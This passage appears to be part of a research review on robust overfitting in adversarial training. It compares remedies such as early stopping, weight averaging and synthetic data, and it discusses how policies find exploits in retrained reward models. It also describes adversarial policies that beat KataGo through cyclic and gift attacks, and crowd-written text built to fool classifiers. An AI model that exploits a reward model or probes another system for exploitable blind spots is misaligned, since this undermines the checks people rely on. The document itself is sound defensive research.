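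Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted images by their current loss under attack. Leaving out small-loss images ended robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images, starting at about epoch 100, did not. The most harmful images were those whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped.

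The two results may concern many of the same images. A hard image can have a large loss at epoch 90 and a small one at epoch 150, once the network has fitted it. But this does not fully reconcile the results, because leaving out large-loss images from epoch 100 should have excluded many hard images before the network fitted them. Tracking individual images through training would show how much the two groups overlap.

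### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

An attack within the usual limit leaves "cat" as the best single label for a photograph of a cat, but it can make the photograph more ambiguous. Suppose the attacked version should be labelled 90% cat and 10% other animals. Training still labels it 100% cat. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) show in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that over many similar images, this is equivalent to mislabelling about 10% of them. For small attacks, their lower bound on this label noise rises with the attack limit, and it is higher when the original photographs are already ambiguous.

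They tested the idea without an attack that adapts during training. They used an already robust classifier to generate adversarial versions of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on those fixed images in the ordinary way. The network overfitted markedly with a perturbation limit of 16/255. It did not overfit when trained on the unaltered images or on images with Gaussian noise, even at a noise level of 80/255.

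This experiment shows that overfitting does not require an attack that keeps adapting to the network, and that altering the images is not enough to cause it. For reward models, this suggests that a frozen exploit set could cause overfitting by itself, especially if some of its labels are wrong or too certain. The evidence is limited to a small dataset and is clearest for attacks stronger than usual.

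The label-noise explanation also fits what happens in very long runs. Ordinary networks trained on partly wrong labels can get worse on new data and then improve again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. When Dong, Liu and Shang trained a fairly large network adversarially at a constant learning rate, its robust test error started falling again after about 1,000 epochs. Medium-sized networks only got worse after their peak, and small ones kept improving. Rice and colleagues had concluded from much shorter runs that double descent could not explain robust overfitting.

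Dong, Liu and Shang replaced the one-hot labels with softer ones based on the predictions of an earlier robust network. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.9 points to 0.25. Correcting wrong labels should have this effect, but softer labels also limit overconfidence in general, which could explain the improvement too.

### The drop in the learning rate

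Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to a change in the balance between the weight updates and the attack. When they kept the learning rate constant on CIFAR-10, robustness on test images levelled off and did not fall. Whenever they lowered the rate, robustness began to decline immediately, and larger cuts made the decline worse.

To see what the network was learning, they saved adversarial examples that had fooled it at epoch 60 and tested them on checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards. When the learning rate stayed constant, the later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. When the learning rate was lowered, the later checkpoints classified most of them correctly, but robustness on test images did not improve.

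Their explanation uses non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict a category but that an attack can easily change. An attack on a dog photograph might add faint patterns that the network associates with cats. The network can fit many of these examples only at a low learning rate, and in doing so it learns to associate those cat patterns with the label "dog". A test photograph of a cat may already contain such patterns, so an attack needs to change it less to make the network label it "dog".

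If this is right, then if training dogs, for example, were often mistaken for cats before the learning rate fell, test cats should increasingly be mistaken for dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of mistake rose after the learning rate fell and stayed near zero when the rate was constant. The finding supports their explanation, but label noise could also produce it, because an ambiguous photograph labelled "dog" with complete certainty teaches the network much the same false association.

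But robust overfitting cannot require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Xiao and colleagues saw robustness decline with the learning rate held at 0.01, and in the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, robustness began to decline before the learning rate changed. Robust overfitting more likely requires a learning rate low enough for the network to fit small details of individual images. This is compatible with the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe, in which a sudden drop is one way to reach such a rate.

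### Separating the images from the attack

The ablation by Yu, Han and colleagues removed images and their adversarial changes together. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately. From epoch 100, they removed either the small-loss images entirely or only the adversarial changes to them. Removing the images greatly reduced robust overfitting, but removing only the changes did not. The researchers concluded that robust overfitting came from the natural images rather than the changes made by the attack.

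Their later experiment suggests a different reading. They kept the small-loss images and varied the strength of the attack on them from 0 to 24/255. Stronger attacks produced milder robust overfitting, which almost disappeared above about 16/255. At zero strength, the model trains on unaltered photographs, which are the easiest to fit. Training on images that have become too easy may therefore be harmful, whatever made them easy.

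The cutoff for "small loss" on CIFAR-10 was 1.7, which means the network gave the right category a probability of 18%. Random guessing among ten categories gives 10%, or a loss of 2.3. Leaving out images with losses below the cutoff therefore excludes most images that the network already handles reasonably well, and it stops the network from fitting any image closely. That could prevent overfitting even if no particular group of images caused it.

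Yu, Shi and colleagues also tried to induce the decline. Between epochs 50 and 100, before robust overfitting normally starts, they applied an extra adversarial change to each training image before attacking it as usual. Robustness on test images fell, and gradually increasing the size of the extra change produced a curve resembling robust overfitting. They propose a feedback loop in which the network becomes more robust on training images than on test images, and attacks on the training images then start to disrupt patterns that would have been useful on other images, widening the gap. The experiment shows that such changes can reduce robustness, but it doesn't establish that the same process causes the decline in normal training.

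### Features shared between categories

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of features that several categories share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But in a photograph of a car, the wheels also raise the score for "truck", and the loss with one-hot labels penalizes any probability given to "truck". Once the robust training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars.

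To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature of the network contributed to the score of the correct category on attacked test images. They measured how similar the average contributions were for each pair of categories and added up the positive similarities. On CIFAR-10, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 at the last checkpoint.

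They also prove, for a simple three-class problem, that shared features always help robust classification but that adversarial training discards them above a certain attack strength. Softer labels raise that threshold. The theorem describes the final solution rather than the order in which a network learns, so it does not by itself predict a peak during training.

The evidence from real networks is mostly correlational, since no experiment restored the shared features while holding everything else fixed. The similarity score also doesn't track robustness over the whole run. Between epoch 10 and the last checkpoint, the score fell from 16.7 to 9.0, but robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.5%. Losing shared features might still contribute to the decline after the peak, but other things the network learns must matter as well.

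*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers the competing interpretation that the network keeps the useful features, but memorized noise makes them easier to override. Its evidence is that test images that lose their robustness are usually still classified correctly when unaltered. That observation alone doesn't show that the useful features survive, because a network that stopped using a car's wheels could still recognize the unaltered car from its other features.

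### Where the explanations agree and conflict

According to most of these accounts, the network fits attacked training images late in training in ways that do not generalize to unseen ones, and softer labels should help. Successful remedies are therefore weak evidence for any one cause, because a softer label simultaneously corrects label noise, discourages memorization and preserves shared features.

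The account based on balance gives an adapting attack a central role in robust overfitting, while the experiment with frozen images shows that overfitting can occur without one. But that experiment did not measure how much an adapting attack contributes to overfitting, so both mechanisms could operate in normal adversarial training.

Very strong attacks offer another possible test, because if label noise were the only factor, stronger attacks should generally make overfitting worse. Wang and colleagues found that overfitting peaked at a perturbation limit of about 10/255 and then declined, which they attribute to attacks becoming too strong for the network to memorize. Wei and colleagues found that their networks learned fewer shared features under strong attacks, and they attribute the decline to the networks having fewer such features to lose. The decline is only weak evidence against label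 noise as the sole factor, because accuracy starts lower under strong attacks, and it does not distinguish between the other two explanations.

The training objective itself might cause robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that earlier explanations do not identify a fundamental limitation of adversarial training. It proposes an alternative in which the attack aims directly at a wrong answer instead of maximizing the loss that training minimizes. Robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments. However, changing the objective also changes which examples the network sees and how closely it fits them, so this result also has several possible interpretations.

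No experiment has yet shown which explanation is correct. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists explanations based on data requirements, stability, training dynamics and the complexity of what a network must represent. A better test would independently vary the labels, the learning rate and whether the attack adapts, while tracking the same images throughout.

### A working definition of memorization

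The word "memorization" has several meanings in this literature. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses it for fitting random labels, fitting hard adversarial examples and excessive confidence in one-hot labels. Wang and colleagues define a falsely memorized feature as one that the network can fit robustly on training data only after the learning rate drops, but that is not robust on new data. This definition is precise but difficult to check, because it refers to every network that training could reach.

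A definition based on accuracy is easier to apply to other models. Take a set of adversarial examples $G$ and a held-out set $G'$ produced in the same way. Train one model with $G$ and another without it, keeping everything else the same. If $A_1$ is the accuracy of the model trained with $G$ and $A_0$ the accuracy of the other, then

$$\text{memorized gain} = \big[A_1(G)-A_0(G)\big]-\big[A_1(G')-A_0(G')\big].$$

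The first bracket is the improvement on the training examples $G$, and the second is the improvement on similar unseen examples $G'$. If the labels are random across ten categories, there is nothing to generalize, so a model that goes from 10% to 100% accuracy on $G$ stays at 10% on $G'$ and has a memorized gain of 90 points.

For a reward model, accuracy can be measured as the share of pairs in which a good response scores higher than an exploit. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which the exploit copies the prompt, and developers use half of them for retraining. When trained without that half, the reward model ranks 20% of the pairs correctly in both halves. After retraining, it ranks 98% correctly in the half it trained on and 60% in the other. The improvements are 78 and 40 points, so the memorized gain is the 38-point difference, and the other 40 points carried over to unseen pairs.

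Developers could detect robust overfitting only by measuring accuracy on both sets at several checkpoints, because a gain from memorization is not enough to count as robust overfitting. The two sets must use different prompts, since a reward model that remembers a prompt could otherwise appear to generalize. The result applies only to exploits like those in $G'$.

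## Trials of early stopping, weight averaging and more data

A remedy for robust overfitting can stop robustness from declining late in training, raise its peak, or both. Papers often report the gap between the best and final checkpoints, but a small gap can be misleading because a network that never becomes very robust has little robustness to lose. A stricter test compares the final checkpoint trained with the remedy to the best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training. Several standard remedies for overfitting fail this test, and additional training images pass it by the widest margin.

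### Choosing a checkpoint on held-out images

For early stopping, the developer holds out some images from training. After each epoch, the training program attacks these images with PGD and saves the weights if robust error has reached a new low. The developer then uses the saved weights instead of the final ones. With only 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, Rice and colleagues selected a checkpoint whose robust error was within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint in hindsight.

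With a sample of 1,000 and an error rate near 47%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the peak from the end of training, which were eight points apart in the original experiment, but not to rank neighbouring epochs reliably. The loss of only 0.2 points suggests that choosing a slightly wrong epoch does little harm.

The program has to attack the held-out images again at every check. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that an example is adversarial only in relation to a particular network. A change that fools the network at epoch 60 may not fool it at epoch 150. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, later checkpoints classified most of the saved adversarial examples correctly without becoming more robust on test images. A developer who attacked the held-out images once and reused the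 results could see the error fall and keep training well past peak robustness.

For images, running a fresh attack at every check adds only about 2% to the computation, because each epoch already runs ten PGD steps on 49,000 training images and the check runs them on another 1,000. The equivalent for a reward model would be to train a new policy against every checkpoint, which takes far more computation. A frozen exploit set is a practical substitute, but it can go out of date in the same way.

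Early stopping can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which often keeps rising after robustness peaks. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Dong, Liu and Shang, the most robust checkpoint classified 82.7% of unaltered test images correctly and the final checkpoint 84.9%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) describes such mismatches as frequent, but they are evidently not always large.

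### Penalties and altered images

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. An ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, and an ℓ2 penalty adds their squares, so both discourage large weights. Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image, and mixup blends two images and their labels. They tried a range of strengths for each remedy and reported the best. They also added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set, using an ordinary classifier to label them.

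| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error | Error on unaltered images, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% to 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.4% to 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% | 14.9% to 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.4% to 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 19.0% to 23.3% |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 17.2% to 23.0% |

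For early stopping, the "final" figure is from the checkpoint chosen using held-out images. The paper gives two values for the ℓ2 penalty, 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in the appendix, both well above 46.9%.

Cutout, mixup and both penalties all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Their best checkpoints beat early stopping alone by a few tenths of a point at most. Stronger penalties eventually removed the gap between training and test error, but only because the network then fitted the training images poorly too. Rice and colleagues likewise found that cutout and mixup were either too weak to prevent robust overfitting or so strong that they kept the network from learning well.

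In the last column, the best checkpoints with an ℓ1 penalty, an ℓ2 penalty or cutout had error rates on unaltered images about two to three points lower than the early-stopped network's. These appear to be single runs, and the exact epoch of the best checkpoint may account for some of the difference. Still, a developer who cares about ordinary accuracy could reasonably combine early stopping with a stronger ℓ2 penalty.

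### Averaging the weights

Each weight update depends on a small batch of images, so a network's weights keep moving around even when its overall performance is steady. Weight averaging smooths out this movement. The training program keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every update moves it a small part of the way towards the current weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

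The weights θ′ are an exponential moving average of the weights θ. The network continues to train with θ, and the developer tests and uses θ′. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as a common value for the decay rate τ.

Suppose one weight has an average of 0.400 and a current value of 0.600. With a decay rate of τ = 0.995, the new average is 0.995 × 0.400 + 0.005 × 0.600 = 0.401. If the current value stays at 0.600, the average reaches about 0.527 after 200 updates, which is 63% of the way. An exponential average mainly reflects roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) updates, which is 200 here. With the usual batches of 128 images, an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 updates, so 200 updates are about half an epoch.

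An average of several networks can be more robust than the individual networks. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained two networks separately and averaged their predictions, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.4% for a single network to 55.7%. Averaging the weights of nearby checkpoints approximates averaging their predictions if the network's output changes almost linearly between them.

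Training a real committee adversarially takes a lot of compute. Hwang and colleagues also point out that if PGD attacks each member separately, the committee never trains on the strongest attacks against the whole, but if PGD attacks the whole committee, its members train on weaker attacks against themselves and become more alike. Weight averaging mostly avoids this problem because there is only one network to attack.

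Hwang and colleagues used a plain average of the weights over the last four epochs, or 1,564 updates. Starting at epoch 100, they replaced the network's weights with this average at the end of each epoch before continuing training. They also multiplied the learning rate by four. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 53.0% to 58.6%. Both figures come from the best checkpoint, so the method raised peak accuracy rather than only preventing the decline.

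Averaging accounts for only part of that gain. Hwang and colleagues also tripled the chance of selecting training images that the averaged network had misclassified. Without this change, accuracy was about 56.1%, so averaging and the higher learning rate together contributed about three points. Selecting hard images more often added another 2.5 points, which is surprising given that Dong, Liu and Shang ended robust overfitting by removing the hardest images. The two results are compatible if hard images raise peak accuracy and worsen the later decline, but neither experiment tested this.

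Other early studies also favoured weight averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues report that *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) found that it improved robustness across many networks and datasets and made the result less sensitive to when training stopped. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined averaging with softer labels from earlier networks. Across five datasets, this raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 3.7 to 6.7 points, though these gains come from the combination rather than from averaging alone. Chen and colleagues report that it balances the two kinds of accuracy better than early stopping does.

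*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested weight averaging more directly by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with five methods, with and without averaging, three times each. HAT and ARoW are further variants of adversarial training, and ARoW is the paper's proposed method. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Without averaging | With averaging | Change in points |
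|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.35% | 53.98% | +2.63 |
| TRADES | 53.16% | 54.31% | +1.15 |
| HAT | 53.38% | 54.63% | +1.25 |
| ARoW | 52.95% | 55.21% | +2.26 |
| MART | 50.95% | 48.94% | −2.01 |

The differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard errors of no more than 0.17 points. With averaging, four methods improved and MART got worse, also losing more than six points of accuracy on unaltered images. MART's loss of robust accuracy showed up only under the stronger attack. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its robust accuracy appeared to rise slightly, from 55.7% to 56.0%.

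MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, as does the selection method of Hwang and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues tested their method mainly with PGD attacks. One attack of 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but AutoAttack combines several kinds of search and might have found more failures. The 2.5-point gain from selecting hard images is therefore less certain than the gain from averaging, which other studies have reproduced with stronger attacks.

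### Averaged weights can still overfit

An exponential average gives old weights less and less influence, so if training continues long enough after robustness peaks, almost everything in the average comes from the period of decline. Rebuffi and colleagues observed this in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After the learning rate fell, the averaged network was more robust than the unaveraged one, but it too became less robust over time. Its robustness dipped briefly right after the learning rate drop, while the average mixed very different weights from before and after the drop.

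A longer memory keeps earlier checkpoints in the average for longer, but it also includes more of the later checkpoints once robustness starts to decline. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained on ordinary images, shifted slightly at random, robustness was highest at a decay rate of 0.9925, a memory of about 133 updates. They used large batches of 512 images, so this was roughly 1.4 epochs. The same decay rate can therefore cover a very different number of epochs in an experiment with another batch size.

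The best memory length for weight averaging also depends on the training images. CutMix replaces a patch of each image with a patch from another. Without averaging, CutMix kept robustness steady after the learning rate fell, but the best checkpoint was no better than with ordinary images. With averaging, robustness rose until the end of training, and longer memories always helped. Under a strong mixture of attacks, CutMix with averaging reached 57.5% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% for averaging with ordinary images. On a much larger network, the figures were 60.1% and 57.2%.

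This result qualifies the conclusion of Rice and colleagues that altering images does not improve on early stopping. They tried cutout and mixup without weight averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues found that cutout, mixup and CutMix each improved robustness once they added averaging. Their explanation is that CutMix produces a series of checkpoints with similar overall robustness but different mistakes. Of 10,000 attacked test images, each of three such checkpoints misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging can correct some of these mistakes, but it cannot do much when the later checkpoints are worse overall.

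The explanation does not fit all their figures. Averaging added about five points of robust accuracy with CutMix and less than one with randomly shifted images, as expected. But when the training images were unaltered, it added about 7.5 points, from 42.3% to 49.7%. Robust overfitting should be severe there, so the gain from averaging can't simply grow as overfitting shrinks.

The best time to start averaging also varies between datasets. Hwang and colleagues could start at epoch 100 on CIFAR-10, but overfitting on SVHN began at such inconsistent points that they averaged from the start of training. A developer who has to tune both the starting point and the memory on held-out images already does most of the work that early stopping requires.

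*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) describes a method that learns multipliers for the changes made to a network's weights during training. The paper found no drop in robustness between the best and last checkpoints of two networks on CIFAR-10, even under AutoAttack. The multipliers became very small after epoch 150 in one network and epoch 100 in the other, so the weights almost stopped changing. The method therefore looks more like automatic early stopping than a way to make long training beneficial.

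### Perturbing the weights and softening the labels

Adversarial weight perturbation applies the idea of an attack to the network itself. If $R(\theta)$ is the network's loss on attacked images, training minimizes

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\,\le\,\gamma\|\theta\|} R(\theta+v)$$

The program first attacks the images as usual. It then finds a small change $v$ to the weights that increases the loss, calculates the training gradient with the changed weights, and applies the update to the original ones. The limit γ is usually 0.01, so $v$ is at most about 1% of the size of the weights. Training this way favours weights that still do well after small changes, and makes it harder for the network to fit individual images using finely balanced weights.

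*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compared the method with plain PGD training on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under two kinds of limit on the attack, and found that it improved robustness on test images in every case. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the method raised the best accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.3% to 55.5% and narrowed the gap between the best and last checkpoints. That paper's modified version of the method reached 58.6%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because gains against PGD can disappear under stronger attacks, as the results for MART show.

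Dong, Liu and Shang used self-distillation to counter label noise, which changes the labels instead. A first network is trained adversarially, and a second network of the same design then trains on labels based on the first one's predictions. For each attacked image, the new label is λ times the first network's prediction plus 1 − λ times the original label. Before mixing, the prediction is adjusted by a temperature T, which makes it less confident when T is greater than 1. Suppose the adjusted prediction for an attacked photograph of a cat is 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% everything else. With λ = 0.8, the new label is 68% cat, 24% dog and 8% everything else.

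The choice of T and λ matters a great deal. Dong, Liu and Shang compared the fixed values suggested by Chen and colleagues (T = 2 and λ = 0.5) with values that gave the most accurate probabilities on held-out images. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints.

| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Fixed softening | Tuned softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% to 41.4% | 48.8% to 46.3% | 49.1% to 48.8% |
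| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% to 19.8% | 25.8% to 23.6% | 26.4% to 26.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2% to 15.4% | 17.9% to 17.2% | 18.3% to 18.4% |

With tuned labels, the last checkpoint was more robust than the best checkpoint of ordinary training on all three datasets, by 1.2 to 1.5 points. On unaltered images, it was 1.6 points more accurate than the last checkpoint of ordinary training on CIFAR-100, and under half a point less accurate on the other two. Self-distillation can therefore avoid the compromise that early stopping sometimes requires. It requires a second full training run, however, and the first network must already be reasonably robust for its predictions to be useful.

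### Extra and synthetic images

In the comparison by Rice and colleagues, the 500,000 extra images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. They lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Half of each training batch came from the original set and half from the new images, so every epoch took twice the computation.

Their robust error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points late in training without a clear upward trend, so the final error of 47.1% does not show a severe decline. Using held-out images to choose a checkpoint was still useful, but here it helped avoid an unlucky epoch rather than a steady loss of robustness.

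When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the training data of a larger network, robust overfitting disappeared completely. Weight averaging then raised robustness further, so it must do more than counteract overfitting.

Suitable extra photographs are not always available, so researchers also generate images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) explains that a generator can either produce images of a requested category or produce unlabeled images, which a classifier trained on the original images then labels. Adversarial training then uses real and synthetic images together, with a setting that controls how much the synthetic ones count.

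*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found that training on images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, helped considerably more than training on images from older generative adversarial networks. Diffusion images raised robust accuracy by up to 7.5 points over earlier methods that used no additional real photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 60.6%, slightly above the 59.5% of an earlier method that used additional real photographs.

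Better diffusion models improved the results again. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100 with the usual limit of 8/255. These results beat the previous records by 4.6 and 8.0 points, and also exceeded results that relied on external photographs.

These experiments used no external dataset, so the added variety came from the generator's pictures rather than new photographs. This complicates the idea that robust overfitting comes simply from a shortage of information. A network may also benefit from training on many different images instead of on attacked versions of the same ones hundreds of times. Record accuracies do not settle this question, because they measure the finished network rather than how far its accuracy fell from its peak.

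Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 further, to about 74%, by choosing the sizes of the network and the synthetic dataset more carefully. They estimated that people would label only about 90% of such attacked images correctly, because some attacks change a small image enough that its original label no longer fits. If so, a perfect score is not a sensible target.

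Checkpoint selection is still in use as well, as the advice in the 2026 study of the Muon optimizer shows.

### How the remedies rank

Comparisons between papers are a poor basis for ranking these remedies. A small change in weight decay can alter robust accuracy by more than seven points, more than most of the gains from averaging or softer labels. Comparisons within one paper, with the same network and training schedule, are better evidence.

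Early stopping has the strongest evidence. It works whenever robustness peaks before training ends, requires few extra resources for images, and remains useful alongside every other remedy, but it cannot raise the peak. More training images have the best evidence for raising it. They produced a gain of 6.5 points in the direct comparison by Rice and colleagues, and the curves of Rebuffi and colleagues show no robust overfitting with them. They rank second only because they require a suitable source of images and considerably more computation.

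Weight averaging ranks next. It usually adds one to three points, and more when combined with CutMix, but it can fail badly with a particular training method and does not reliably prevent the decline. Tuned self-distillation has closed the gap more consistently, on three datasets and under a strong attack, but it ranks slightly lower because the clearest evidence comes from one group. Adversarial weight perturbation follows, with consistent gains but less evidence from strong attacks. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, cutout and mixup rank last when used alone, although cutout and mixup are more useful with averaging.

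## Repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go and text classification

Most image experiments use one attack procedure throughout, whereas a new policy searches each retrained reward model for exploits. Closer comparisons are a Go program that researchers attacked and retrained nine times, and text classifiers retrained on examples that people wrote to fool them. The retrained models mostly resisted the attacks they had trained on. New searches still found failures, though they often took more effort.

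### Nine rounds of training in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Yet Tony Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a program that loses to human amateurs beat KataGo in 97% of games.

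The adversary program won with a cyclic attack, which the project website *Adversarial policies in Go* illustrates. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it keeps predicting a win even after the ring is lost.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness through training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the retrained KataGo until it won most games or reached a compute limit.

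The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. Each visit adds about one position to the search, so KataGo examines about 512 positions at 512 visits. More visits give the search a better chance of exposing a mistake in the network's estimates. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

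At 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. After nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This adversary never played the versions of KataGo from the intermediate rounds. Trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, it won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits.

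That percentage understates how much compute the attack used relative to the defence. The final KataGo took about 28,300 GPU-days to train, but 21,700 of those went into the original program. The fresh attack took about 1,400 GPU-days, or 21% of the roughly 6,600 that the nine rounds added.

KataGo's defence generalized to unseen inputs under the same attack but not to a fresh attack, so the failure was not robust overfitting. When Tseng and colleagues ran the last round of defence longer than usual, KataGo's win rate against its training adversary stayed at about 97%. At only 8 visits, the win rate rose from 49% to 74%. KataGo also kept playing new games, so it was winning from positions it had not trained on.

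### Variants that look alike to a person

The adversaries in all nine rounds and the fresh adversary used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to human players. Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can virtually always capture the inside group before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo learned to handle each version without learning this general rule.

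One likely reason is that the attacks were too similar. Each adversary started from the weights of the previous one, so the search mostly explored variations on one idea. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, which limited how many KataGo could train on. KataGo's convolutional network doesn't seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and a cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

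KataGo's developer had similar results. From December 2022, he started a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. Playing with 4,096 visits, the December 2023 version still lost 65% of games to a newly trained cyclic adversary. With 512 visits, it lost 91% of games to a new kind of exploit, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating board positions stops it from capturing one back.

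The developer then added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the first adversary's win rate had fallen to 3% and the second's to zero. But Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the May version, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the cyclic attack.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent study of several agents playing together, also retrained agents against fixed attackers. It reports that the agents' robustness collapsed when the attackers were retrained too and the number of attackers changed. Because both changes happened at once, it is unclear how much of the collapse came from new tactics.

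### What became more expensive

The nine rounds did not make KataGo harder to beat at low visits. The fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended program.

The defence helped more when KataGo searched further. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% even at ten million. The fresh adversary no longer worked at every setting. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and its training had stopped making progress. The adversary from the ninth round won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, but it took about five times as much compute to train as the fresh one.

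The defended KataGo also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original when both used 4,096 visits. The self-play games were meant to prevent this but did so only partly.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless it was tuned to the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained reinforcement learning agents with six defences and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest against another. An attacker that did well against an old defence may therefore make a new defence look safer than it is.

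### Text written to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used people as the attackers. The task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies a statement about a passage as true, false or neither. Crowd workers wrote statements, saw the model's answers immediately and kept trying until it answered wrongly or they ran out of attempts. Other people checked the labels. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model on all the data so far.

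The models became harder to fool after the first round. The model was confirmed to have misclassified 18% of the workers' statements in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third. But other things changed besides retraining. The target model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger language model, in the later ones, and the third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources.

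BERT's results are a better measure than RoBERTa's of how far the training generalized, because BERT was the target only in the first round. Each test set consists of statements that fooled that round's target, which partly explains RoBERTa's low scores on the later sets. The table shows BERT's accuracy as the researchers added data, on a task where guessing gives 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
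|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| With all three added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Adding a round's data raised accuracy on that round's test by at least 12 points, but raised it on the next round's test by only about 4. The workers wrote the later statements to fool a model already trained on the earlier ones, so the easily corrected mistakes were mostly gone. The second round's data raised accuracy on the first round's test by 13 points, so later data still helped with older attacks.

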